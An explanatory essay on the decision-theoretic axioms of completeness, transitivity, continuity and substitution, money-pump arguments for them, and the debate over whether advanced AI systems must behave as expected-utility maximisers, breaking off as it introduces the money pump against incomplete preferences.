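# Which coherence axioms an AI agent's choices must satisfy to count as rational

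## Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of the work in the field starts from a short list of conditions on preferences, called axioms, which goes back to a 1944 book on game theory by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions is coherent, which means that one numerical scale can describe all its preferences, including those between risky options. The entry *Decision Theory* (2015) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coherence as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside whether the agent's desires are good and its beliefs reasonable.

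Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the axioms, first to define a rational agent and more recently to test language models. They disagree about which axioms an AI agent must satisfy to count as rational, and about whether satisfying them is enough.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a final result the agent may care about, described in as much detail as its preferences require. If an agent cares how it got its money, $100 earned and $100 stolen are two outcomes, but if it cares only about the amount, they are one. David Poole and Alan Mackworth write in the section *Preferences and Utility* of their university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, "Outcomes are whatever the agent has preferences over."

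An agent usually chooses an action whose outcome depends partly on chance. Decision theorists therefore model actions as lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. The usual notation for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C is pA + (1 − p)C. The plus sign means that the agent gets either A or C by chance, never both. A sure outcome is also a lottery, one that gives a single result with probability 1.

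The prize in a lottery can be a ticket for another lottery. The standard theory treats this compound lottery as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same final odds, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of winning a car is equivalent to a 25% chance of winning it. Poole and Mackworth call this condition "no fun in gambling". On their account, an agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw can still meet the condition, because the description of the outcomes should include its pleasure in gambling.

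The theory defines all its preference relations from a single one, A ≽ B, which means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent prefers A (A ≻ B) if it finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. It is indifferent (A ∼ B) if it finds each at least as good as the other, so that it ranks them exactly equal. If it finds neither at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked, which some authors call a preferential gap. The Stanford entry gives a plausible example, in which one option has two more people in the world learn to read and the other has two more people live to sixty. Indifference and unranked pairs are easy to confuse, but if an agent is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, while an unranked pair can stay unranked after such an improvement.

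### Choices as evidence

Most of what anyone knows about an agent's preferences comes from its choices, but how closely the two are linked is disputed. On the revealed-preference view, which is popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose. Preferring tea to coffee means taking the tea when both are available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement about which option is better. Such a judgement explains the choice, so the two must be distinct.

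Whether the completeness axiom needs a separate argument depends on whether preferences are choices or judgements. If they are choices, and an agent facing two options must end up with one of them, then every pair has a ranking and completeness holds automatically. Completeness doesn't follow in this way if preferences are judgements, because an agent may well choose between two options without having judged how they compare.

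Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* gives several reasons for caution about inferring preferences from choices. Real agents never face most of the pairs of options that the theory needs, so the evidence has to include choices they would make as well as those they do make. An indifferent agent may pick at random, and an observer who sees only the pick cannot tell whether it reflects a preference. An agent may also misunderstand the offer. Someone who takes an apple because they mistake the banana for wax has not shown a preference for apples over bananas. The offer itself can also change what the agent believes. Schwarz imagines a choice between peace in Syria for sure and a lottery that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who really faced that choice would have to revise many beliefs about how the world works, and would choose based on the revised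 beliefs.

In his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023), Daniel Hausman writes that economists regard a choice as an action, which physical constraints and beliefs help to determine. Two agents with opposite preferences can therefore make the same choice if their beliefs about the options differ in the right way. Choices are evidence of preferences, and good evidence when the agent plainly understands its options, but inferring preferences from choices requires assumptions about what the agent believes.

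### The four axioms

In the table, A, B and C can be any options, sure or risky, and p is a probability between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | An everyday violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | A graduate with two job offers, one near her parents and one in the field she loves, ranks neither above the other and does not rank them level. |
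| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | A guest prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. |
| Continuity | If A is preferred to B and B to C, some chance mixture of A and C is ranked equal to B. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C for some p | A driver would like to arrive a minute early, but not at any risk of killing a child, however small. |
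| Substitution | Replacing one part of a lottery by something preferred makes the lottery preferred, whatever the other parts are. | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p above 0 | A traveller prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, but prefers a raffle ticket for Paris to an equally good ticket for Rome. |

An agent that satisfies completeness and transitivity can rank all its options from best to worst, with ties allowed but no incomparable pairs or cycles. An agent with circular preferences is open to a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

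Continuity is the most technical of the four axioms. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some chance p of A at which the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C. As p rises from 0 to 1, the lottery changes from C, which the agent likes less than B, to A, which the agent likes more. Poole and Mackworth prove that the preference flips at a single value of p, using completeness, transitivity and a further condition, monotonicity, under which an agent prefers a larger chance of the better outcome to a smaller one. They need continuity only to show that the agent is indifferent at that value. The driver in the table prefers arriving at the usual time to any lottery with some chance of killing a child, but prefers saving a minute for sure to arriving at the usual time. The preference therefore flips at p = 1, and no value of p makes the driver indifferent.

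Schwarz's version of the axiom doesn't mention indifference. It requires one lottery between A and C that is better than B but worse than A, and another that is worse than B but better than C. The driver fails this version too, because no lottery meets the first requirement.

But no finite series of questions could show that the driver violates continuity. The economist Isaiah Andrews observes that continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite collection of options (Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*). However many risks the driver has turned down, he might still accept a smaller one that nobody has offered him. A tester who reports that an agent violates continuity must therefore have assumed something about choices the agent was not offered.

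Most authors call the substitution axiom independence. A lecture slide from Columbia University, *Expected-Utility Axioms*, calls it the "Substitution Axiom or Sure-thing principle". Schwarz adds "of irrelevant alternatives" in brackets. This is a little unfortunate, because other authors use that phrase for a different condition, about adding an option to a menu.

The versions also differ slightly in strength. In the table, a strict preference for A over B implies a strict preference for the lottery with A over the lottery with B. Poole and Mackworth require only that if A is at least as good as B, the lottery with A is at least as good as the lottery with B. Options the agent ranks equal can therefore replace each other in any lottery. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, start from a strict preference for one option and conclude only that the lottery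 with that option is at least as good as the other.

Suppose an extremely cautious agent ranks lotteries only by their worst possible prize. It prefers Rome to Paris but is indifferent between the two raffle tickets, because the worst outcome of either is winning nothing. This agent satisfies the weak versions of the axiom and violates the strict one. Poole and Mackworth exclude it with a separate axiom, monotonicity, but the strict version makes that axiom unnecessary. Raising the chance of A from 30% to 40%, where the alternative is B, amounts to replacing B with A in a tenth of the lottery, and strict substitution already makes that an improvement.

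Authors count the axioms differently. Poole and Mackworth list six because they count monotonicity and the condition on compound lotteries separately. Schwarz lists five. In a list of four, the condition on compound lotteries is part of the definition of a lottery.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that it made sense to assign numbers to desires. They argued that choices can show that someone likes tea more than coffee, but not that she likes it twice as much. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee only an ordinal utility function, whose numbers are higher for more preferred options and carry no other information.

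Averages of utilities are meaningless when the utilities only rank outcomes. In an example from the Stanford entry, one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3 and a toss over the second averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But replacing 5 with 10 preserves the ranking and raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now looks better. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an agent cannot sensibly maximise it on a scale that allows such changes.

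Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between risky options reveal how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later found a simpler way to measure this. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, and is indifferent exactly when their expected utilities are equal. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that choices obey given axioms exactly when they can be described as maximising some quantity.

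A small case shows how the scale comes about. Let A be a new bicycle, B a second-hand one and C no bicycle, and let the agent prefer A to B and B to C. The zero and the unit are a matter of convention, as they are for temperature, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Next, look for the chance of A that makes a lottery between A and C exactly as good as B for sure. Completeness ensures that each comparison along the way has an answer, and continuity ensures that some chance yields indifference. Suppose the chance is 70%:

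B ∼ 0.7A + 0.3C, and so u(B) = 0.7.

The scale now settles comparisons that nobody has put to the agent. Offer it a coin toss between B and C. By substitution, the lottery that the agent ranks equal to B can take B's place in the toss without making the toss better or worse. What remains is a half chance of a 70% chance of A, which is a 35% chance of A:

0.5B + 0.5C ∼ 0.5(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.5C = 0.35A + 0.65C.

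The toss is worth 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of A, otherwise C. If the agent is offered a 40% chance of A, otherwise C, it must prefer this to the 35% chance because A is the better outcome. By transitivity, it must also prefer it to the toss. If it still chooses the toss, it has either violated one of the axioms or was never indifferent at 70%.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. On a scale with C at 20 and A at 100, B would be at 76, the toss at 48 and the 40% chance at 52, in the same order as before. Outcomes better than A or worse than C get their numbers in much the same way. If a 50% chance of a better outcome D, otherwise C, is exactly as good as A, then u(D) = 2 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

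Poole and Mackworth's proof generalises this procedure. They take the best and worst outcomes as fixed points. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery over the best and worst. Any lottery then reduces to a lottery between the best and worst, in which the chance of the best equals the original's expected utility. The agent can therefore compare two lotteries by comparing two chances. It is easier to prove the converse, that an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so they can always be ordered, and the order has no loops. They are also averages, so they change smoothly as the weights change and rise when one of their parts does.

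### What the theorem leaves open

A lottery's probabilities are given, but few real choices come with stated odds. Ramsey, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved theorems that derive both utilities and credences (degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1) from preferences alone. These theorems need more axioms, some of which are hard to defend. Ramsey's method requires a proposition that the agent does not care about and believes to degree exactly one half (say, that the number of stars is even), and it is difficult to see why a rational agent should have one. Schwarz thinks that Savage's axioms also include conditions that nobody can seriously regard as requirements of rationality. Whether credences are subject to norms that don't concern choice is a separate question.

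The theorem also justifies only an "as if" description of the agent. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* makes this point in response to the worry that nobody has precise numerical desires. It replies that an agent with suitable preferences can be represented as having such desires, and that decision theory need not presuppose more than that. Sunehag and Hutter take a similar view of the beliefs in their own theorem. The decision maker might be a human, a dog, a computer or a set of rules, and an accurate account of how it reaches its decisions might not mention probabilities. Coherent choices therefore do not prove that a system contains a utility function or computes an average. The claim that u measures what the agent really wants needs a further premise, which Schwarz includes in his list of premises.

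The theorem also doesn't favour any particular utilities. Poole and Mackworth write in their textbook that "rationality does not impose any conditions on what the utility function looks like." Their example is Chris, who has $29 and badly wants a toy that costs $30. Chris will stake $9 to win $1 on a coin toss. The bet loses $4 on average, but it is rational by the axioms because losing $9 matters little to Chris and gaining the thirtieth dollar matters a lot. Someone who takes a million dollars for sure over a coin toss for two million or nothing is also rational by the axioms. Andrews applies the point to AI systems, noting that a model can satisfy every axiom, and so act on well-defined beliefs and utilities, even when both are terrible.

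The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, and an agent that violates them is not a counterexample. The conclusion that rational agents maximise expected utility requires a further premise, that rational agents satisfy the axioms. There is no mathematical proof of that premise, so each axiom needs a philosophical defence.

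### Rational agents in AI

AI textbooks tend to deal with this point by definition. Poole and Mackworth define a rational agent as one that obeys their six axioms, though they tell readers to decide for themselves whether this technical definition matches their intuitive notion. They argue for completeness in one sentence, saying that an agent must act, and by acting it prefers one outcome to the other, explicitly or implicitly. This argument relies on the revealed-preference view, and a reader who thinks of preferences as judgements has no reason to accept it. Poole and Mackworth's (2023) slides for the third edition of the book still begin with completeness, transitivity and monotonicity. Sunehag and Hutter also use "rationality" to mean internal consistency.

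*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), found no unified account of what a rational agent is. Some of the definitions they collect, such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's, concern how well an agent does. In Russell and Norvig's terms, an agent is perfectly rational if it maximises expected utility with every action, and boundedly optimal if it does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also separate rational behaviour from rational reasoning, and remark that behaviour is easier to assess because it is easier to observe.

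Standards for coherence can be divided in a similar way. Choice-based standards apply only to the pattern of an agent's choices, while attitude-based standards require that the agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together and that its choices follow from them.

The axioms serve a different purpose for each of three kinds of AI agent. The most familiar kind is a language model asked to choose. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models questions that test the four axioms and measured the share of decisions that complied. They were looking for a stable ordering of the options, one that does not change with the wording of the question or the way it is asked.

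Such tests adapt the classical theory of revealed preference considerably. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the theory presumes a single agent that chooses from explicit budgets, whereas testers of language models treat the prompt as a kind of budget and the generated text as the purchase. Adapting an axiom sometimes changes its meaning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) to measure completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that always named one of the options would score perfectly on this measure, even if it ranked none of the pairs.

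A trained policy is a learned rule for choosing a system's next action based on what it has observed so far. Sunehag and Hutter's example is a cleaning robot that earns rewards for collecting dust and penalties for falling down the stairs. In their setting the designer supplies the rewards, so the utilities are known from the start, and they use the axioms to derive the agent's implicit beliefs about the environment. The derivation works only for an agent that can respond sensibly to every possible reward scheme. A robot with one job may get by with rougher beliefs, such as that one route is more likely than another to be clear, without assigning probabilities.

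The third kind of agent is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any that exists. It has made no choices to test, so writers on AI safety use the axioms to predict what it would be like. Some expect it to satisfy all four, reasoning that any violation would eventually make it lose something it values.

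## The case for requiring all four axioms

The most widely used argument for the axioms is that an agent whose preferences violate one is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent would accept but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers conclude that such preferences are irrational. Some writers on AI safety conclude that advanced AI systems will not have such preferences, which is a different claim and needs different support.

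### Paying to go in circles

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this argument into AI safety in 2007 and 2008. In his example, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

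In the money pump for transitivity, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a few cents for the option it prefers. The agent starts with A. A dealer offers to swap A for C for one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The dealer then offers to swap C for B, and B for A, for one cent each, and the agent accepts both times. It now holds A again but is three cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

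The agent in a money pump can lose anything it would rather keep, such as the time it spends trading, instead of money. Circular preferences also don't have to be silly. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues in 1955. A candidate for a university post prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. He prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because an extra $1,000 is a lot of money. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each switch to a post he prefers, until he is back at the post he started with.

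Yudkowsky also applies the argument to agents whose preferences are not obviously circular. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges. She lost three apples because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two or three. If she had traded at consistent rates, she would have behaved as if each fruit had a fixed utility for her.

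A similar argument covers probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It will give up an apple for a bet that returns 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails, because it values the bet at 1.04 apples.

Yudkowsky thinks that many arguments of this kind reach the same conclusion: if an agent doesn't waste things it values, we can view it as having probabilities and utilities and as maximising expected utility. About AI, he claims only that if humans can't catch a powerful system wasting anything, they may as well model it as coherent, because they won't be able to see whatever incoherence remains. He doesn't claim that a machine will be perfectly coherent, since that would take too much computation in complicated problems.

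### An agent that sees the trades coming

The three-cent pump works only on an agent that treats each trade as if it were the last. Gustafsson doesn't find this version very convincing. A dealer who knows something the agent doesn't can take money from anyone, so a loss is evidence of irrational preferences only if the agent knew about the whole series of offers in advance. An agent that knows about the whole series can use backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last offer.

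If the agent reached the last offer, it would hold B and would pay a third cent for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and three cents poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and one cent poorer. The agent prefers C, so it would refuse the second offer. Foreseeing this, it accepts the first offer, because it prefers having C for a cent to keeping A. It makes only one swap and loses nothing by its own standards.

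Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) redesigned the money pump for this agent in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays a cent and keeps A. | The dealer makes offer 2. | Accept, because refusing would lead to B, and it prefers A less a cent to B. |
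| 2 | It swaps A for B. | The dealer makes offer 3. | Accept, because refusing would lead to C, and it prefers B to C. |
| 3 | It swaps A for C. | It keeps A and pays nothing. | Accept, because it prefers C to A. |

The reasoning runs from the bottom row to the top. The agent pays a cent at once, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. In effect, it pays to protect A from its own later choices. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible, given what those choices would be. He criticizes the circular preferences, which are the reason the agent can't rely on itself to keep A. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning leads the agent to pay more than a million dollars, as long as its preferences don't change when small sums are added to the options.

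An earlier pump, which Gustafsson credits to Wlodek Rabinowicz, also worked on agents with foresight. In it, the dealer repeats the offers that the agent turns down. But the agent has to predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, and the pump works only if the agent expects to be rational from then on. An agent that has just chosen irrationally has little reason to expect this. The rebuilt pump avoids the problem because the rational response to the first offer ends the series. If refusing the first two offers could be rational, the agent would go on to take C, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake after all. The agent would therefore take B at the second offer, which makes refusing the first a mistake.

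### What the rebuilt pump assumes

Several of Gustafsson's assumptions are mild. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small enough cost. The series of offers has to be possible, but it need not be likely. If preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises. Gustafsson defends this last assumption by saying that there is no such thing as rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which dealers it happens to meet.

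He also makes a more contentious assumption, which he calls decision-tree separability. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it could have had earlier. An agent that rejected this could escape the pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then carrying out the plan, keeping A at the third offer even though it would prefer C. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

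Gustafsson thinks that options the agent has passed up are sunk costs, and that only its preferences among the remaining options should guide it. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. The money pump argument needs the stronger claim that sticking to the plan would be irrational. If rationality merely permits resoluteness, an agent with circular preferences can avoid exploitation without doing anything irrational. Rabinowicz also questions whether being open to exploitation always proves irrationality. According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that arguments from losses over a series of choices have no validity.

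The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a different escape, self-regulation, which doesn't require the agent to look back. Where possible, the agent avoids any option that might lead to a result it would not choose from the full list of results. It would never choose A less a cent from a list that includes A, so it turns down the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still applies to this agent, and he builds another pump for it. Suppose the agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of A, B or C. It can pay one cent to keep the ticket and be left alone. If it refuses, the draw takes place, and the dealer then offers, for two cents, to replace the prize with the one the agent prefers (A with C, B with A, or C with B). The agent would always accept, so refusing would leave it with the same chances of each prize but two cents poorer. Whether it pays or refuses, it ends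 up with something worse than the free ticket, so self-regulation gives no guidance, and the agent pays the one cent.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) give a more general reason to doubt that money pumps alone can establish the axioms. They define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. An agent could be invulnerable by never trading, but the behaviour in their result also meets a further requirement, which they call maximal opportunism. They have to add two more conditions to derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle (a close relative of substitution).

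This is consistent with Gustafsson's argument, which also uses separability and other assumptions to reach the axioms. But the premise that an agent should avoid sure losses is too weak to establish the axioms on its own, because someone who rejects the other assumptions can reject the axioms and still avoid sure losses.

### Ties and the other axioms

Transitivity restricts ties as well as strict preferences, so an agent without circular preferences can still violate it. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so she is indifferent between the options in each pair. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences, and the pump in the table doesn't work on her.

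Gustafsson adds small costs to make the agent's preferences cyclic. If she is indifferent between one lump and two, she should prefer one lump for free to two for a cent. Likewise, if she is indifferent between two lumps and three, she should prefer two for a cent to three for two cents. But she likes three lumps enough to prefer three for two cents to one for free, which completes the cycle.

This argument relies on the idea that any small cost breaks a tie. Gustafsson admits that this idea is a special case of transitivity, so he offers another argument that uses lotteries. In it, A is strictly better than B, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A. Three tickets assign these prizes to the same three events, in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Compared event by event, the first ticket is never worse than the second and is better once. The second has the same advantage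 over the third, and the third over the first. An agent that always prefers the ticket with this advantage must therefore have circular preferences. But that preference rests on a dominance principle for lotteries, which anyone who doubts substitution may also doubt.

Gustafsson's arguments for the four axioms build on each other. His money pump for completeness assumes none of the other three. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his money pump for substitution assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three of the others. If the pump for completeness fails, the ban on circular preferences survives, but the arguments for full transitivity, substitution and continuity all lose a premise, so completeness matters more than its reputation as a technicality suggests. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he describes as almost a money-pump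 argument.

### Whether "coherence theorems" exist

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than some available alternative, unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect the axioms to a utility function, but neither concerns losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, and an agent with impeccable credences can still have circular preferences. The best candidate for a theorem linking the axioms to losses is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility. It links undominated policies for acting on observations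 to expected utility maximisation. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't give anyone a reason to accept those two axioms.

Yudkowsky concedes part of this in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he writes that nothing he has shown is really a coherence theorem and that his examples are intuitive arguments that such a theorem should exist.

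A natural reply to Thornley combines the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem with money pumps. The theorem implies that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility violates at least one of the axioms. All of these agents are open to a sure loss if, for each axiom, there is a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. It hardly matters whether this combination is called a theorem. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs the AI argument in this form, with a representation theorem and a separate exploitability argument for each axiom.

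The reply shows that Thornley's objection does not by itself refute the argument from sure loss. But money pumps, unlike a proof of the theorem, need contestable assumptions about how agents should choose over time. The combined argument can be no stronger than the weakest of its four pumps. Thornley rejects the pump for completeness, arguing that an agent can avoid the loss by considering options it has already turned down, and nobody has produced a true pump for continuity.

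### From rational agents to advanced AI

Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires the axioms, advanced AI systems may not satisfy them. He is asking whether the preferences are rational, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone actually meeting a dealer whose series of offers would lead them to a loss. But anyone predicting what AI systems will be like has to consider how likely such losses are. Engineers could also build a system that uses resolute choice, sticking to a plan against its current preferences, even if doing so is irrational.

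Bales examines the prediction for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), by which he means AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The argument he reconstructs has two premises, that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss and that AGIs will not be exposed in this way. It concludes that AGIs will act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects both premises. He adds that the argument is useful only if knowing its conclusion would help people predict what AGIs will do, and he rejects that claim too.

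The argument from exploitability fails because an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. Such an agent may pay a cent to avoid a 1% risk of a terrible outcome, and the same cent to avoid a risk of 0.01% or one in a trillion. It reduces its risk each time it pays, so there is no sure loss, though the behaviour may look foolish. Bales doubts that AGIs would necessarily avoid this behaviour, since a system that gave infinite weight to some kinds of suffering would act this way. He doesn't think this defeats the argument, because a defender could drop continuity and use a weaker formal model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. He disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds for the purpose of modelling an AGI's behaviour.

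The claim that AGIs will avoid sure losses has more intuitive appeal. Developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and being easy to exploit looks like a kind of incompetence. Bales points out that company boards are also under heavy pressure to decide well, and many vote by majority. Three directors with transitive preferences can, by majority vote, prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Presumably the risk of exploitation is small in practice, or voting has advantages that outweigh it. He calls this only suggestive. A board is a group, and a single AI system may be easier to make consistent.

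Bales mainly argues that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and a would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer. Satisfying the axioms also gives no protection against fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the market. Consistency takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and computing the best option exactly can be intractable. An AGI with circular preferences even has a reason not to remove them from its successor. If the AGI prefers C to A and the successor has the opposite preference, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the AGI regards as paying to make things worse. Bales does expect some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that a system meets often or in which exploitation is a serious risk.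 This view is fairly close to Yudkowsky's claim about systems that humans can't catch wasting anything.

Katja Grace asks when this pressure would have any effect, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). For the possibility of losses to make a system more coherent without outside help, she argues, something like four conditions have to hold:

1. The system can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in the relations between many preferences.
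2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the system to make the problem a priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates the system to become coherent. It might instead infer that losing the money is good, because each of the trades was good.
4. The system is able to change its own preferences.

An outside party with power over the system, such as its developer, could make the change instead. But developers already have a reason to want the system's preferences to match their own, and Grace doubts that coherence adds much to it. Overall, she describes a force towards coherence that may often be too weak to matter. It also acts only on systems that have preferences.

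Bales's last objection is that the prediction doesn't tell us how a system will behave unless we know roughly what the system wants. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a high value to exactly those actions and no value to anything else. Even the agent that paid three cents to get its own property back could be maximising expected utility, if it cared about holding different things at different times.

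Grace accepts the logical point but thinks it matters less in practice. AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start with preferences about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and a system that becomes more coherent will likely end up with a tidier version of those preferences. If it used to trade a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less, and so pursue its original goals more effectively.

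## The case for letting a rational agent leave options unranked

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, substitution and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on whether a rational agent has to rank every pair of options. Most people don't seem to rank every pair. A graduate might have two job offers, one near her parents and one in the field she loves. She knows the salaries and the hours and has thought about the jobs for weeks, but she still doesn't prefer either. She has no fixed rate at which she would exchange evenings with her family for more interesting work. Moral goods, such as helping people learn to read and helping them live longer, can be just as hard to compare.

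Bales, Cohen and Handfield write in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that preferences that leave some options unranked are ubiquitous in ordinary life. Standard decision theory treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield think the theory should change. In a related argument about AI, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that utility functions don't account for the possibility that human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. They also argue that neither humans nor AI systems need to comply with expected utility theory to be rational. If they are right, a system that ranks every pair of options on someone's behalf will sometimes act on a ranking that the person doesn't have.

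### The small-improvement test

The graduate might just be indifferent between the jobs. Suppose the employer near her parents offers another $500 a year. If she had ranked the jobs exactly equal, she would now prefer the one near her parents. If she still has no preference, she had not ranked them.

Let A+ be a slightly better version of A. An agent that prefers A+ to A and ranks A equal to B must, by transitivity, prefer A+ to B. If it doesn't, it did not rank A and B as equal. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An extra dollar in one pot makes that pot the better choice, but someone with no preference between the egg and the album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

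The test also weakens the argument that an agent's preferences are automatically complete because it has to choose something. That argument considers one pair of options at a time. Suppose an agent picks A about half the time when the alternative is B, which looks like a tie. Suppose it also picks A+ about half the time when the alternative is B, but always picks A+ over A. If picking each option half the time means their utilities are equal, no utility function fits all three patterns. So even someone who thinks preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice can find an unranked pair if they look at three pairs instead of one.

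*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) shows that when the options are finitely many sure outcomes and the agent's preferences contain no cycles, the only obstacle to describing those preferences with a utility function is a trio of options in which the agent prefers one to another and ranks the third against neither. If there is no such trio, every missing preference can count as a tie.

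A defender of completeness can reply that the graduate has a ranking but hasn't discovered it yet. If she thinks one job might be $10,000 a year better for her than the other, or $10,000 worse, a $500 raise won't settle her uncertainty. This describes some hard choices fairly well. It is less convincing when more information and thought make no difference, and it doesn't apply to a system deliberately trained to leave options unranked.

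### The pump for completeness

The money pump against unranked pairs needs only two offers, and the agent knows about both in advance. The agent holds A+. A dealer offers to swap it for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A. The agent doesn't rank B against A+ or A, so it can accept both offers without going against any preference. It then holds A, although it could have kept A+. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

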